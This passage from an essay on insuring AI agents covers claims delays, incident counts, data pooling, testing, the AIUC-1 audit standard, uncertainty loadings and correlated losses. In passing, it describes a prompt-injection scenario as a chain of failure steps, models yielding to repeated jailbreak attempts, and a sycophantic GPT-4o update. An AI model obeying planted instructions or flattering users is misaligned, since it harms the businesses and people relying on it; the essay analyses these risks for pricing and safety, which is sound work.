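These calculations assume that the insurer learns about a loss as soon as it happens. In the Air Canada case, the passenger relied on the chatbot in November 2022, but the tribunal didn't order the airline to pay until February 2024, 15 months later. That was a small dispute, and larger ones can take longer. An article by the actuary James Li for the Casualty Actuarial Society describes a lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants. A court allowed the case to proceed in July 2024 and certified it as a nationwide collective action in May 2025, but neither ruling decided whether Workday owed anyone money. Insurers don't have to wait for the final payment, since they estimate the cost of open claims, but relying on those estimates makes the price more uncertain.

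AI products change faster than this. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars and 45 for aircraft. If a version lasts eight months and its claims take 15 months to settle, two newer versions will be out before the insurer knows what the first one cost. The insurer can apply the first version's record to the newest one, but only by assuming that the two are equally safe. A car insurer has time to correct its prices while the same model is still on the road.

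### What the public record contains

Public databases count incidents, and their totals differ. Hinton (2026) reports the MIT AI Risk Initiative's counts in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, an account of a report by the insurer Allianz. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the Stanford AI Index's counts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 179 | 307 | 453 |
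| Stanford AI Index | 149 | 233 | 362 |

Both counts grew about two and a half times, so they differ less in their trend than in their level. Both are probably far too low, because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents and the law requires them to report only serious ones. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, its reports are voluntary and vary in quality, and its trends are only indicative.

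Even if these counts were complete, an insurer could not calculate a price from them alone. It would also need to know how many tasks were performed and how much each incident cost, which the public databases generally don't record. CSIS regards missing data on the frequency and size of losses as the first problem to fix, because all pricing depends on both.

The total number of incidents is also small. By July 2026, the entry numbers in the AI Incident Database (2026) had reached 1,618, about one and a half times the 1,082-claim standard, across all kinds of AI and harm. Many of the entries can't be used to estimate how often agents make mistakes. TechRound (2026) reports that deepfakes accounted for 179 of the database's 346 incidents in 2025.

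Lawsuits at least involve claims for money, but they are similarly lopsided. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI rarely appear. Copyright suits over training data are a poor guide to a per-task charge. EconoFact notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one, but that dispute was about how the company obtained and used books, not how many tasks its models completed.

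Estimates of the number of lawsuits also conflict. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted just over 700 US lawsuits about generative AI from 2020 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. The two figures cannot be counts of the same thing, though both sources report growth of around 140% in the last year.

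The failures that a developer could fix are especially hard to find in court. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded AI incidents with US federal court opinions. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems account for 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart in the opinions. Some of these incidents may have led to settlements or state court cases, and many probably never became claims.

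Insurers' own files should be better, since they record what each claim cost. But according to Hinton, Allianz finds that AI losses are often filed under cyber, directors' liability or product liability. Allianz also finds that most insurers are not yet equipped to track these losses. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but AI is not among the top 20 causes of claims in Allianz's data. Allianz is building a system to classify claims by cause.

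Even with a better label, only some AI claims would help insurers price safety. Allianz's "direct" losses, in which the AI's own error or decision does the harm, are the only ones that show much about how safely the system works. Allianz also counts suits against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, frauds that criminals carried out with AI, and outages that lasted longer because a business depended on AI. In one case, a retailer used AI to manage its warehouses, and staff had to go back to paper when an outage that the AI had not caused hit its supply-chain platform.

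Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* reports that in 2026, underwriters of lawyers' professional liability said for the first time that they were seeing AI-related claims. In earlier surveys, underwriters had expressed only concern.

### Incidents per unit of use

The index by Trout and colleagues is the best-known attempt to calculate an incident rate from the public record. It measures incidents using public databases, lawsuits and AI companies' disclosures about misuse, and usage using message volumes, business spending on AI models and token counts. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents therefore rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by the 80% or so mentioned earlier.

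A fall is plausible because usage grew so much faster than reported incidents, but its size is much less certain. Trout and colleagues say that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the index combines very different things. The estimate also depends on what share of incidents become public. If that share halved over the two years, perhaps because journalists lost interest in routine chatbot errors, the real fall would be 60% rather than 80%. Part of the fall may also come from users learning which jobs AI does well, which makes AI use safer without any improvement in the models.

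An insurer that accepted the 80% figure and assumed that the average cost of a claim had not changed would cut the class rate in the example from 3.1 cents to about 0.6 cents. That could keep the insurer from overcharging the whole market, but a change in a class rate does not reward one developer for being safer than another.

### The anaesthesia Closed Claims Project

Trout and colleagues' main example of successful data pooling comes from medicine. Malpractice premiums for anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, and in response insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project. It collects confidential files on claims that insurers have finished handling, which analysts use to find out what went wrong and recommend safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices had their premiums cut by 15% to 25%.

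Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Premiums dropped substantially even though the average payment per paid claim rose. Trout and colleagues say that the project and other work by doctor-owned insurers are widely regarded as a major cause of the fall in deaths. These figures cannot show how much that work contributed, because equipment, drugs and training also changed.

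The project avoided the problem of credibility by pooling claim files. A single anaesthetist has too few claims to prove that a new practice works, but the pooled files can show which practices would have prevented harm. Once insurers accept that evidence, an anaesthetist can get the discount on adopting the practice, without waiting years for a better record. Because the discount is tied to a specific practice, the anaesthetist also knows what to change, which would not be clear from a premium based on their own claims.

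AI insurers could use pooled claims in the same way. Suppose they found that agents with an approval step before irreversible actions caused half as many claims as similar agents without one. Any agent builder that added the step could then get a discount immediately, even with no claims history. Insurers would have to check that the approval step caused the difference, since builders that add one may also be more careful in other ways. Anaesthetists could use the same monitoring practices for decades, but a safeguard that works with one generation of AI models may fail with the next, so insurers would have to keep checking.

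### Why insurers keep their data

Pooling helps the market as a whole, but it can hurt the insurer with the most data. Suppose one insurer covers 100 customers of the improved agent and another covers five. After three months, the first has enough claims to halve its price. The second has 75 claims, which get a weight of 0.26 and justify a cut of only 13%. If the larger insurer shared its claims, the smaller one could match its price immediately. Trout and colleagues observe that companies usually profit from private data in this way in new kinds of insurance, and that those able to price risks others can't earn the most.

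Antitrust law only partly excuses insurers that don't share loss data. It makes agreeing on policy wording or minimum requirements harder, but there are exemptions for sharing loss data that insurers do not always use. Trout and colleagues add that private AI data will lose its value quickly because the technology changes so fast. An insurer therefore gives up less by sharing its data, but the pooled data will also go out of date sooner.

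They want insurers to build a shared database of incidents and near misses that combines public reports with their own claims. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. Both they and CSIS propose a reporting system at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on the one aviation workers use to report safety problems confidentially. CSIS calls its version the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it.

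Counting near misses could shorten the wait considerably, since there are probably many more of them than claims. If the improved agent had ten near misses for every claim, and these also fell by half, three months would produce 150 events and a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.12. But a company will be reluctant to report near misses if each one could raise its premium or help someone sue it. Trout and colleagues therefore want the voluntary reports to be anonymized. Insurers could use anonymous reports to improve class rates and learn which safeguards work, but not to lower a particular developer's price for having fewer near misses.

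## What the developer knows and the insurer does not

An agent builder can tell whether a fix worked from test results, error logs and customer complaints, often within days and without waiting for claims. The insurer usually has a questionnaire that the builder fills in once a year. If the builder could share what it knows in a form the insurer trusted, the insurer could lower the price long before the claims record justified it.

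Before signing the contract, the insurer can't tell how safe the agent is, and afterward it can't see how hard the developer works to keep the agent safe. These two problems need different remedies.

### Hidden quality

Suppose half the builders in a class cause 5 claims per million tasks and the other half cause 15. The average is 10, so everyone pays the 3.1 cents a task from the earlier example, although a safe builder's losses justify only 1.5 cents. If the safe builders decide the cover is a bad deal and leave, the price for the rest rises to 4.6 cents. Trout and colleagues consider the risk of this problem, called adverse selection, high for AI agents because two agents that look alike can differ enormously. Their example is two voice agents that offer financial advice, only one of which has robust output filters and proper human oversight.

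The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 how insurers might sort buyers they can't tell apart, by letting them choose between full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. Ignoring the loading, full cover for a risky builder in the example costs $30,000 a month. A policy that leaves the builder to pay the first $1,000 of each $2,000 claim would cost a safe builder $5,000 a month. A risky builder would want that policy too, because the $5,000 premium plus $15,000 of its own losses is $10,000 less than the price of full cover. If the builder has to pay the first $1,800 of each claim, a risky builder saves only $2,000 a month with partial cover, and may prefer full cover to avoid the uncertainty.

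The safe builder then gets a fair price, but it still pays 90% of every loss itself. Its insurance charge is only 0.1 cents a task, so almost all of its incentive to prevent accidents comes from the losses it keeps. A reliable test would let the insurer offer the safe builder full cover at a low price.

Adverse selection requires that buyers know their own risk, and many deployers may not. In a Deloitte survey that Trout and colleagues cite, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Adverse selection is probably a bigger problem among builders, who test their own products, than among the businesses that buy them.

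### Hidden effort

Suppose the insurer tests a refund agent in January and finds that a person approves every large refund. In March, customers complain about delays, and the builder drops the approval step. The January test was accurate, but the price based on it is now too low. This is moral hazard, and testing before the contract doesn't prevent it. The insurer needs a measure that changes with the builder's effort during the year.

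Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, from *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), holds that a payment should depend on any measure that adds information about effort to what the other measures already show. A noisy measure still belongs in the price, but with a small weight. Claims take so long to show an improvement that almost anything else related to safety would add information, including test failures, near misses and logs of the agent's actions. The principle also favours adjusting the price for bad luck that all builders share. If a fault in one model raises claims for every agent built on it, the insurer learns more about a builder's effort by comparing its claims with other builders' claims than by looking at its raw number of claims.

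Holmström and Paul Milgrom warned in 1991 that when only some parts of a job can be measured, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. Suppose the builder has ten weeks of an engineer's time. Each week spent on mistakes that the insurer's test detects cuts expected losses by $500 a month. Each week spent on robustness to unusual attacks, which the test doesn't cover, cuts them by $1,000. If the premium depends on the test score, a week on tested mistakes saves the builder about $770 a month in premium, while a week on robustness saves nothing. The builder therefore spends all ten weeks on tested mistakes, and expected losses fall by $5,000 a month instead of $10,000.

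Holmström and Milgrom showed that when only some of a person's work is measured, a flat payment can be better than a strong reward for the measured part, provided the person has another reason to do the rest. A developer has other reasons to do unmeasured safety work, such as its reputation, so a large discount for passing a narrow test could make its agent less safe than no discount would.

One remedy is to make the developer keep part of every loss, whatever the cause. In the example, though, it would have to keep about 61% of each loss before improving robustness became more profitable than reducing the mistakes the test measures. Another remedy is a broader test, or one whose contents change and stay secret. An insurer can apply both results by including test scores in the price but limiting their weight according to how much of the real risk the test covers.

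### What the model developer can see

Cyber insurers can scan a company's systems from outside for open ports and malware. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve argues that this won't work for AI agents. Testing a public chatbot may show how well it resists malicious prompts, but not what authority the agent has, what data it can reach or when it needs approval.

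The model developer sees much more, because every request to the model passes through its servers. Trout and colleagues list the data that insurers would want from the developer. The main items are below, with some reasons for caution.

| Data | What an insurer could infer | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the builder has switched to a model that the insurer hasn't tested | The builder can change everything else about the agent and keep the model |
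| Tool calls | How often the agent moves money, runs code or writes to outside systems, and whether approval steps happen as planned | The log may not show whether an action was correct |
| Blocked requests | Whether the agent attracts attacks or misuse | A stricter filter also raises the number |
| Safeguard settings | Whether the builder has turned off the developer's content filter | The builder may run a better filter of its own |
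| Types of output | Whether a customer-support agent has started giving financial advice | Broad categories hide individual mistakes |

Insurers would get this data through partnerships with model developers and cloud companies, as some cyber insurers already do with cloud companies. Trout and colleagues expect such partnerships to follow an early period of labour-intensive audits. The partnerships would make cover cheap enough for smaller businesses, since the insurer wouldn't have to inspect each one.

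Some of the data would be more useful for deciding when to retest an agent than for directly setting the price of its insurance. In its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including a new model version, different safety settings, new tools, higher transaction limits and a new use. A model developer could detect several of these the same day. AIUC also recommends relying on records of what an agent did instead of its written reasoning, which may not match the steps it took.

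The data is most trustworthy when the company supplying it isn't the one being charged. A model developer has little direct reason to lie about whether a builder turned off a filter, although it may not want to lose a customer by reporting it. If the insurer also charges the developer for its model's faults, the developer is supplying evidence about itself. It could classify a doubtful failure as the builder's configuration error, or report only the measures on which it does well. Holmström's principle applies to a measure that reflects effort on safety, but a developer that can edit the measure can put its effort into editing instead. The insurer would need to sample the raw logs or have a third party hold them, and it would need to refuse claims from companies that misreport.

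Developers also have reason to keep data from insurers. Proeve says policyholders fear that an insurer will use their data against them in a claim dispute. Insurers, too, have reason not to look for weaknesses. Proeve learned at a cyber insurance firm that an insurer risks a lawsuit if it finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it. He thinks AI makes this problem worse because the weaknesses are harder to define and there is no patch to install.

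Trout and colleagues propose meaningfully lower premiums for developers that give testers deeper access. In theory, this openness could spread. Once the safest developers share their data for a discount, the insurer can assume that the others are worse than average and charge them more, which gives the next-safest group a reason to share. But the insurer can assume this only if developers have no innocent reason to withhold data, and protecting commercial secrets is a common one.

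### Tests in place of claims

Tests can produce evidence much faster than claims do. The agent in the earlier example took three months and three million tasks to produce 15 claims instead of the expected 30. Testers don't have to wait for ordinary work to go wrong, because they can choose hard cases. If the old version fails 5% of hard cases and the new one fails 2.5%, 600 cases will produce about 30 failures from the old version and 15 from the new.

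The insurer needs more information to turn those failures into a price. Suppose 1,000 of every million real tasks are as hard as the test cases, and one failure in five leads to a claim. The old version should cause 1,000 × 5% × 1/5 = 10 claims per million tasks. If the insurer's guesses about the number of hard tasks and the share of failures that lead to claims could each be wrong by a factor of two, the true number of claims could be anywhere from 2.5 to 40 per million tasks, and the right charge from 0.8 to 12.3 cents.

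The comparison between the two versions is much more reliable. The new version halves the expected claims whichever guesses are right, as long as its remaining failures are of the same kinds as before and the builder didn't tune it to the test. So even if a test is a poor basis for setting the price itself, it could be a good basis for setting the discount for an improvement, which is what matters to the developer.

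Trout and colleagues want insurers to use several kinds of test. Benchmarks, which give every model the same questions, help with a first sorting but are less useful for pricing a particular agent. Performance evaluations and red teaming examine that agent directly, and their results go into the pricing formula. Trout and colleagues want red teamers to hold long conversations with the agent, since a model that refuses a harmful request at first may give in by the tenth attempt. In chaos testing, testers give bad data to one agent in a group to see whether the others contain the error. Because the tests examine the current version of a specific agent, they expect the tests to stay relevant when old claims data doesn't.

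The precedents Trout and colleagues cite give partial support. US property insurers already use a fire-protection score, from 0 to 105.5 points, that rates each community's fire service, water supply and emergency communications. A similar schedule for building codes draws on over 1,200 data points. Trout and colleagues say the insurance discounts tied to these schedules exist because the schedules work, but their evidence is an estimate that adopting modern building codes returns $11 for every $1 spent. That shows the codes are worthwhile but doesn't show that a community's score predicts its claims. Nuclear insurance is a closer parallel. They say its pricing was remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very little loss data. But a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI agent, so an engineer's report on it stays valid for longer.

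### The objection from Gallagher Re

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re made the opposing case in June 2026. Its report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, says that current methods of evaluating AI "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, gives the example of Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos model only to selected partners, which kept it from many of the people who would normally evaluate it.

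Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists five gaps that the report identifies:

- Benchmarks measure performance, and a model with a high score can still invent facts or misread instructions in ways that create liability.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
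- Narrow tests push developers towards similar models, which are then more likely to share faults.
- Current methods don't measure whether many customers could suffer the same failure at once.
- Users can give an agent an effectively infinite variety of inputs, and fixed guardrails can't cover them all.

According to the report, top scores have also bunched near the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on a test of advanced science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on a programming test. Newer models have since replaced both, so the bunching has probably not eased.

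These are good reasons not to set premiums from benchmarks. They are less persuasive as objections to the tests that Trout and colleagues prefer for pricing. Gallagher Re's report calls for similar tests, with real-world inputs and adversarial conditions, repeated as models change, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether good enough tests exist yet than about which tests insurers should use. Tests of single agents do not address shared failures. Trout and colleagues have no test for these, so they account for them with a separate loading.

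The argument about restricted models seems to apply to fewer cases than Gallagher Re suggests. Most builders use models that anyone can buy, and an insurer can test a finished agent without studying its model separately. AIUC says that testing only the underlying model can't show whether a particular agent is properly controlled, because much depends on its tools, permissions and approval steps. Restricted access matters most when the insurer wants to cover the model developer itself. Even then, independent testing can be possible, as when the UK AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos.

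Cost may be a more common limit on testing. Running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance. If a full test of an agent cost the same, testing every quarter would cost about 5% as much as the premium in the million-task example. A builder with a twentieth of that usage would spend more on testing than on insurance.

Pocock warns that insurers that don't test may fall back on size and brand as signs of safety, which would favour the biggest developers and concentrate the risk further. Proeve says most underwriters currently ask about governance, such as who approves a deployment. Cyber insurers also relied on asking applicants about their practices, and by his rough account, half of those who said they used multi-factor authentication hadn't set it up properly.

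### Whether any score predicts claims

According to Proeve, an underwriter needs to know that a test result is related to how often losses occur, how large they are and how they combine across a portfolio. He has seen no public demonstration of this. Trout and colleagues don't offer one either, and they accept that nobody yet knows which evaluation methods are most predictive, though they expect early audits to reveal this. The nearest evidence is Xu and colleagues' test on coding-agent logs, which compared their risk score with failed runs, not with claims.

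A useful study need not be very large. Suppose an insurer tested 100 agents that did similar work in similar amounts, and over the next year the half with better scores caused 20 claims and the other half caused 40. If the scores were unrelated to claims and the claims were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 70 such studies. Those 60 claims are far fewer than the 1,082 that a single policyholder needs for full credibility. The insurer would learn from them that the scores put agents in roughly the right order, but not how many dollars each point was worth.

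Until someone publishes such a study, test scores are better suited to setting minimum requirements and modest discounts than to justifying large price differences, though Trout and colleagues hope for more. But an insurer that ignores tests will mostly charge safe and unsafe developers the same class rate, and it has no evidence that they should pay the same.

### Audits under AIUC-1

The most developed attempt to supply insurers with such evidence is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and wider harm to society. Trout and colleagues compare it with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI that doesn't mention invented facts. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards against them and requires an agent to pass tests.

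Schellman, the first audit firm authorized to assess companies against AIUC-1, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps in a company's controls and helps fix them. It then tests the agent for faults such as data leaks and unsafe tool calls, and the auditor decides whether the company meets the standard. This usually takes four to eight weeks. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months to stay valid. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

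AIUC's submission describes controls for a refund agent that restrict which payment tools it can use, limit its transactions, and record each tool call. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and if the agent fails the test, its builder learns what to fix.

Quarterly tests reveal problems much sooner than claims do, but a builder that dropped its approval step the day after a test could still go three months before anyone noticed. If it knew the date of the next test, it could restore the step in time. Tests on random dates, or an alert from the model developer when settings change, would make such a lapse harder to hide. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, says AIUC has published no procedure for handling a failed retest.

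It is also unclear how much a pass lowers the premium. When AIUC launched, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared certified agents to cars with airbags and said they could get better terms (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). If the discount depends only on the certificate, it gives a builder no reason to improve beyond the pass mark. Underwriters would reward further improvement if they used the underlying test scores.

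AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. An audit can give the agent builder a usable signal, but that signal reaches the model developer only if builders choose models based on how the models affect test results.

### When the certifier also sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that the company seeking a certificate chooses its own auditor and decides which of its agents to submit.

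AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, but how much depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard says AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and works on commission for one that is, possibly with a bonus when claims are low. Proeve says the insurer is Beazley.

Suppose AIUC earned a 20% commission and a bonus of up to 5%. On $1 million of premiums, it would receive $200,000 regardless of claims and could lose at most the $50,000 bonus. If lax certification added $300,000 of claims, the insurer would bear most of the cost. The insurer could end the partnership after a bad year, so AIUC would still have reason to be careful, but less than if it paid the claims itself. Companies can also get the certificate without buying the insurance, and when one of their agents fails, AIUC loses some of its reputation but none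 of its bonus.

Insurers have long inspected what they insure, which can be an advantage. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, criticizes proposals to let developers choose and pay the private organizations that certify them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has capital at stake. By that reasoning, the weak point in AIUC's arrangement is that one company does the testing and another pays the claims.

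The arrangement puts AIUC and its insurer in a good position to settle the dispute over tests, because together they should have both the test scores and the insurance claims for the same agents. They could publish the comparison without naming any customer.

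## Pricing a capability that has no loss history

Even an insurer with test scores and claims for the same agents would have to rethink its prices when a new model could do something that earlier models couldn't. A new capability can change how often an agent causes a loss, how much each loss costs and how many customers lose money at once, so last year's rate per task may no longer match the risk.

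Cyberattacks show how quickly AI models can gain a capability that has no loss history. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended one in every completed run, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are evidence of how fast the capability is changing, but they don't measure how often a customer's agent will attack something.

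AI cyber capability has grown faster than forecast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes two AISI estimates of how often the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably finish doubles. The estimate was every 8 months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months in February 2026. An insurer that wrote a one-year policy in November would have expected that length to grow 2.8-fold over the policy's term. The February estimate implied 5.9-fold growth over a year. A task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, but the insurer's assumptions about the danger would already have been out of date.

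### Fewer failures, higher charge

Take the agent from the earlier example, which completes 1,000,000 tasks a month and causes ten claims of $2,000 each, at a charge of 3.1 cents a task. Suppose its builder moves to a new model that can manage a company's network, and customers give it the access to do so. Failures per task halve, but the average claim rises fivefold:

1/200,000 × $10,000 = $0.05

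The expected loss rises from 2 cents to 5 cents a task, so with the same loading the charge should rise 2.5 times, to 7.7 cents. Someone who only counted failures would think the agent had become safer. The fall in AI incidents per unit of use since 2023 is compatible with a rise in expected losses, because it doesn't account for what each incident cost.

The insurer may not notice the change for some time. Suppose 49 claims in 50 still cost $2,000 and the other costs $402,000, for the same average of $10,000. At five claims a month, a $402,000 claim occurs about once every ten months, and there is a 30% chance of none in the first year. Until one occurs, the insurer sees monthly losses of $10,000 instead of $20,000, and a price based on claims would gradually fall towards 1.5 cents.

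A new capability also reaches many customers at once. Trout and colleagues point out that a model release can transform the risks insurers face even if the model has no flaw, because agents can now do more. The release can raise or lower those risks. With Mythos, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An insurer covering businesses against hacking would have to weigh those fixes against what attackers could do with a similar model.

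### Limits and exclusions

An insurer that can't estimate the cost of large claims can refuse to pay all or part of them. For the new version of the agent, this has an odd effect on the charge:

| Cover | Charge per task |
|---|---|
| Old version, full cover | 3.1 cents |
| New version, full cover | 7.7 cents |
| New version, at most $100,000 per claim | 3.0 cents |
| New version, network break-ins excluded | 1.5 cents |

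(The last row assumes that the $402,000 claims are all break-ins.)

With the $100,000 limit, the new version costs about the same to insure as the old one, even though its expected losses are 2.5 times as high. About 3 cents of expected loss per task now falls on the builder, its customers or the victims. The builder has a reason to care about that loss only if it would have to pay for it. Trout and colleagues call exclusions and low limits blunt but effective, and reasonable in a young market. They are effective at keeping insurers solvent, but the price then leaves out much of the change in risk.

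Builders learn even less from an exclusion. In the table, adding a dangerous capability halves the cost of insurance. If the builder then made break-ins ten times rarer, the charge would stay at 1.5 cents, because the policy doesn't cover them. The builder learns that insurers consider the capability too hard to price, which may be worth knowing, but careful and careless builders learn the same thing. Trout and colleagues want insurers at least to exclude AI catastrophes that their policies now cover only because they don't mention them, partly to warn companies that they need to prepare.

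A conditional exclusion would be more useful than an unconditional one. The insurer could restore cover for network break-ins once the builder requires a person to approve changes to access rights. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that insurers who can't price a developer's technical risk could still make cover depend on specified protections, such as defences against prompt injection. The builder would then learn what to fix from the condition rather than from a price.

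### Uncertainty loadings

The insurer could also cover the capability and charge extra because it doesn't yet understand the risk. Suppose it adds 5 cents a task for every agent that can manage a network. A careful builder with expected losses of 2 cents a task would then pay 8.1 cents instead of 3.1, and a careless one with expected losses of 4 cents would pay 11.2 cents instead of 6.2.

The two builders' charges differ by 3.1 cents with or without the extra 5 cents. Because the extra charge is flat, it doesn't reward either builder for being safer, and even a builder with no expected losses would pay it. It could also cause adverse selection, since most of what the careful builder pays is unrelated to its own losses.

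A loading that rises in proportion to expected loss works differently. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives an example for catastrophe bonds, which pay for a disaster with investors' money. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount because the risk is new and hard to estimate:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

At a multiple of five, the developer pays 12% a year. If it cut its expected loss from 2% to 1%, it would pay 6%. But investors would have to believe that the expected loss had halved, and the multiple is high because they have little way to check. If they doubted the improvement and raised the multiple to eight, the developer would pay 9%.

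The discount for giving testers deeper access could come out of this loading, because that access would reduce the insurer's uncertainty. It wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that all developers share, such as how courts will assign blame. If one developer paid for research to reduce that shared uncertainty, most of the savings would go to its competitors, as with a class rate.

### Scenario models

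Instead of adding a round number for uncertainty, the insurer can write down how a large loss might happen. Suppose it expects a serious break-in to cost $12 million and breaks the yearly chance of one into three steps:

- An attacker manages to plant a malicious instruction where the agent will read it (1 in 2).
- The agent's safeguards fail to stop it (1 in 10).
- Nobody shuts the agent down in time (1 in 5).

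Multiplying these gives a chance of 1 in 100 and an expected loss of $120,000 a year. Spread over 12 million tasks, that is 1 cent a task before loading. If the builder adds an automatic cut-off that halves the third chance, the expected loss falls to half a cent a task. Of the ways to handle missing loss data, a scenario model comes closest to giving the builder a list of things to fix.

The price is uncertain because it depends on the insurer's estimate of the overall chance. For the same scenario, an estimate of 1 in 10 gives a price of 10 cents, while 1 in 1,000 gives 0.1 cents. Trout and colleagues therefore want modellers to attach numbers to each scenario, including the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years and how those losses could spread. Better numbers would help insurers decide how much capital to hold. To reward a developer for its safeguards, the insurer would also have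 to adjust the steps in the scenario to reflect them.

Trout offers decent historical evidence that insurers cope fairly well with catastrophes they have identified, even without knowing the odds, and badly with those they have not considered. Life insurers model pandemics and came through COVID-19 without great difficulty. Business-interruption insurers had not planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily, in some cases because courts rejected exclusions the insurers thought they had written. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. These cases are about whether insurers collected enough money overall, which they can do without telling safe customers from unsafe ones.

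### Shorter policies and new versions

A three-month policy lets the insurer correct a bad price sooner than a one-year policy does, but it doesn't give the insurer any more claims to learn from. The developer sees price changes sooner, but it may not be able to tell whether its price rose because of its own product, a competitor's accident or greater caution among insurers generally. Short policies can also discourage investment in safety. If a safeguard costs $100,000 and lowers the developer's premium by $10,000 a month, the discount must last ten months to recover the cost, but a three-month policy guarantees it for only three.

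Repricing at each model version ties a change in the charge to something the developer did. If the charge rises from 3.1 to 7.7 cents on the day the new model goes live, the builder can compare the extra 4.6 cents with what customers will pay for the new capability. It could keep the old model for simple tasks and use the new one only where it is worth the cost. Car insurers can similarly reprice when driving software is updated, since an update can change how safe the software is.

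Before the release, the insurer would need results from tests run with the agent's normal safeguards turned on. It would also have to decide what counts as a new version. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the change within about a week because the model had become sycophantic. An insurer that repriced only when a model got a new name would have missed that change. Model retirements cause the opposite problem, because when a developer withdraws an old model, many businesses have to move to another at the same time, whether or not they want its new capabilities.

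### One model, many customers

Insurance works best when customers' losses are largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 50 chance per year of an AI failure that costs $500,000. If the failures are independent, about 20 businesses have a failure in a typical year, and the insurer pays around $10 million. If all the failures come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $500 million in the other.

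The expected loss is $10,000 a year per business in both cases, but in the second case the insurer needs access to roughly $500 million at any time. If investors want 8% a year for providing it, that costs $40 million a year, or $40,000 per business, which is four times the expected loss.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If each policy's loss has a standard deviation of *σ* and each pair of policies has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average loss across *n* policies is

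*σ*²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *ρσ*²

As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches *ρσ*². In the example, *σ* is $70,000. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss with no correlation and with a correlation of 0.1.

| Policies | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 100 | $7,000 | $23,100 |
| 10,000 | $700 | $22,100 |
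| Unlimited | $0 | $22,100 |

Adding policies beyond the first hundred barely reduces the insurer's risk. However many it sells, the typical swing in its losses stays above twice the expected loss.

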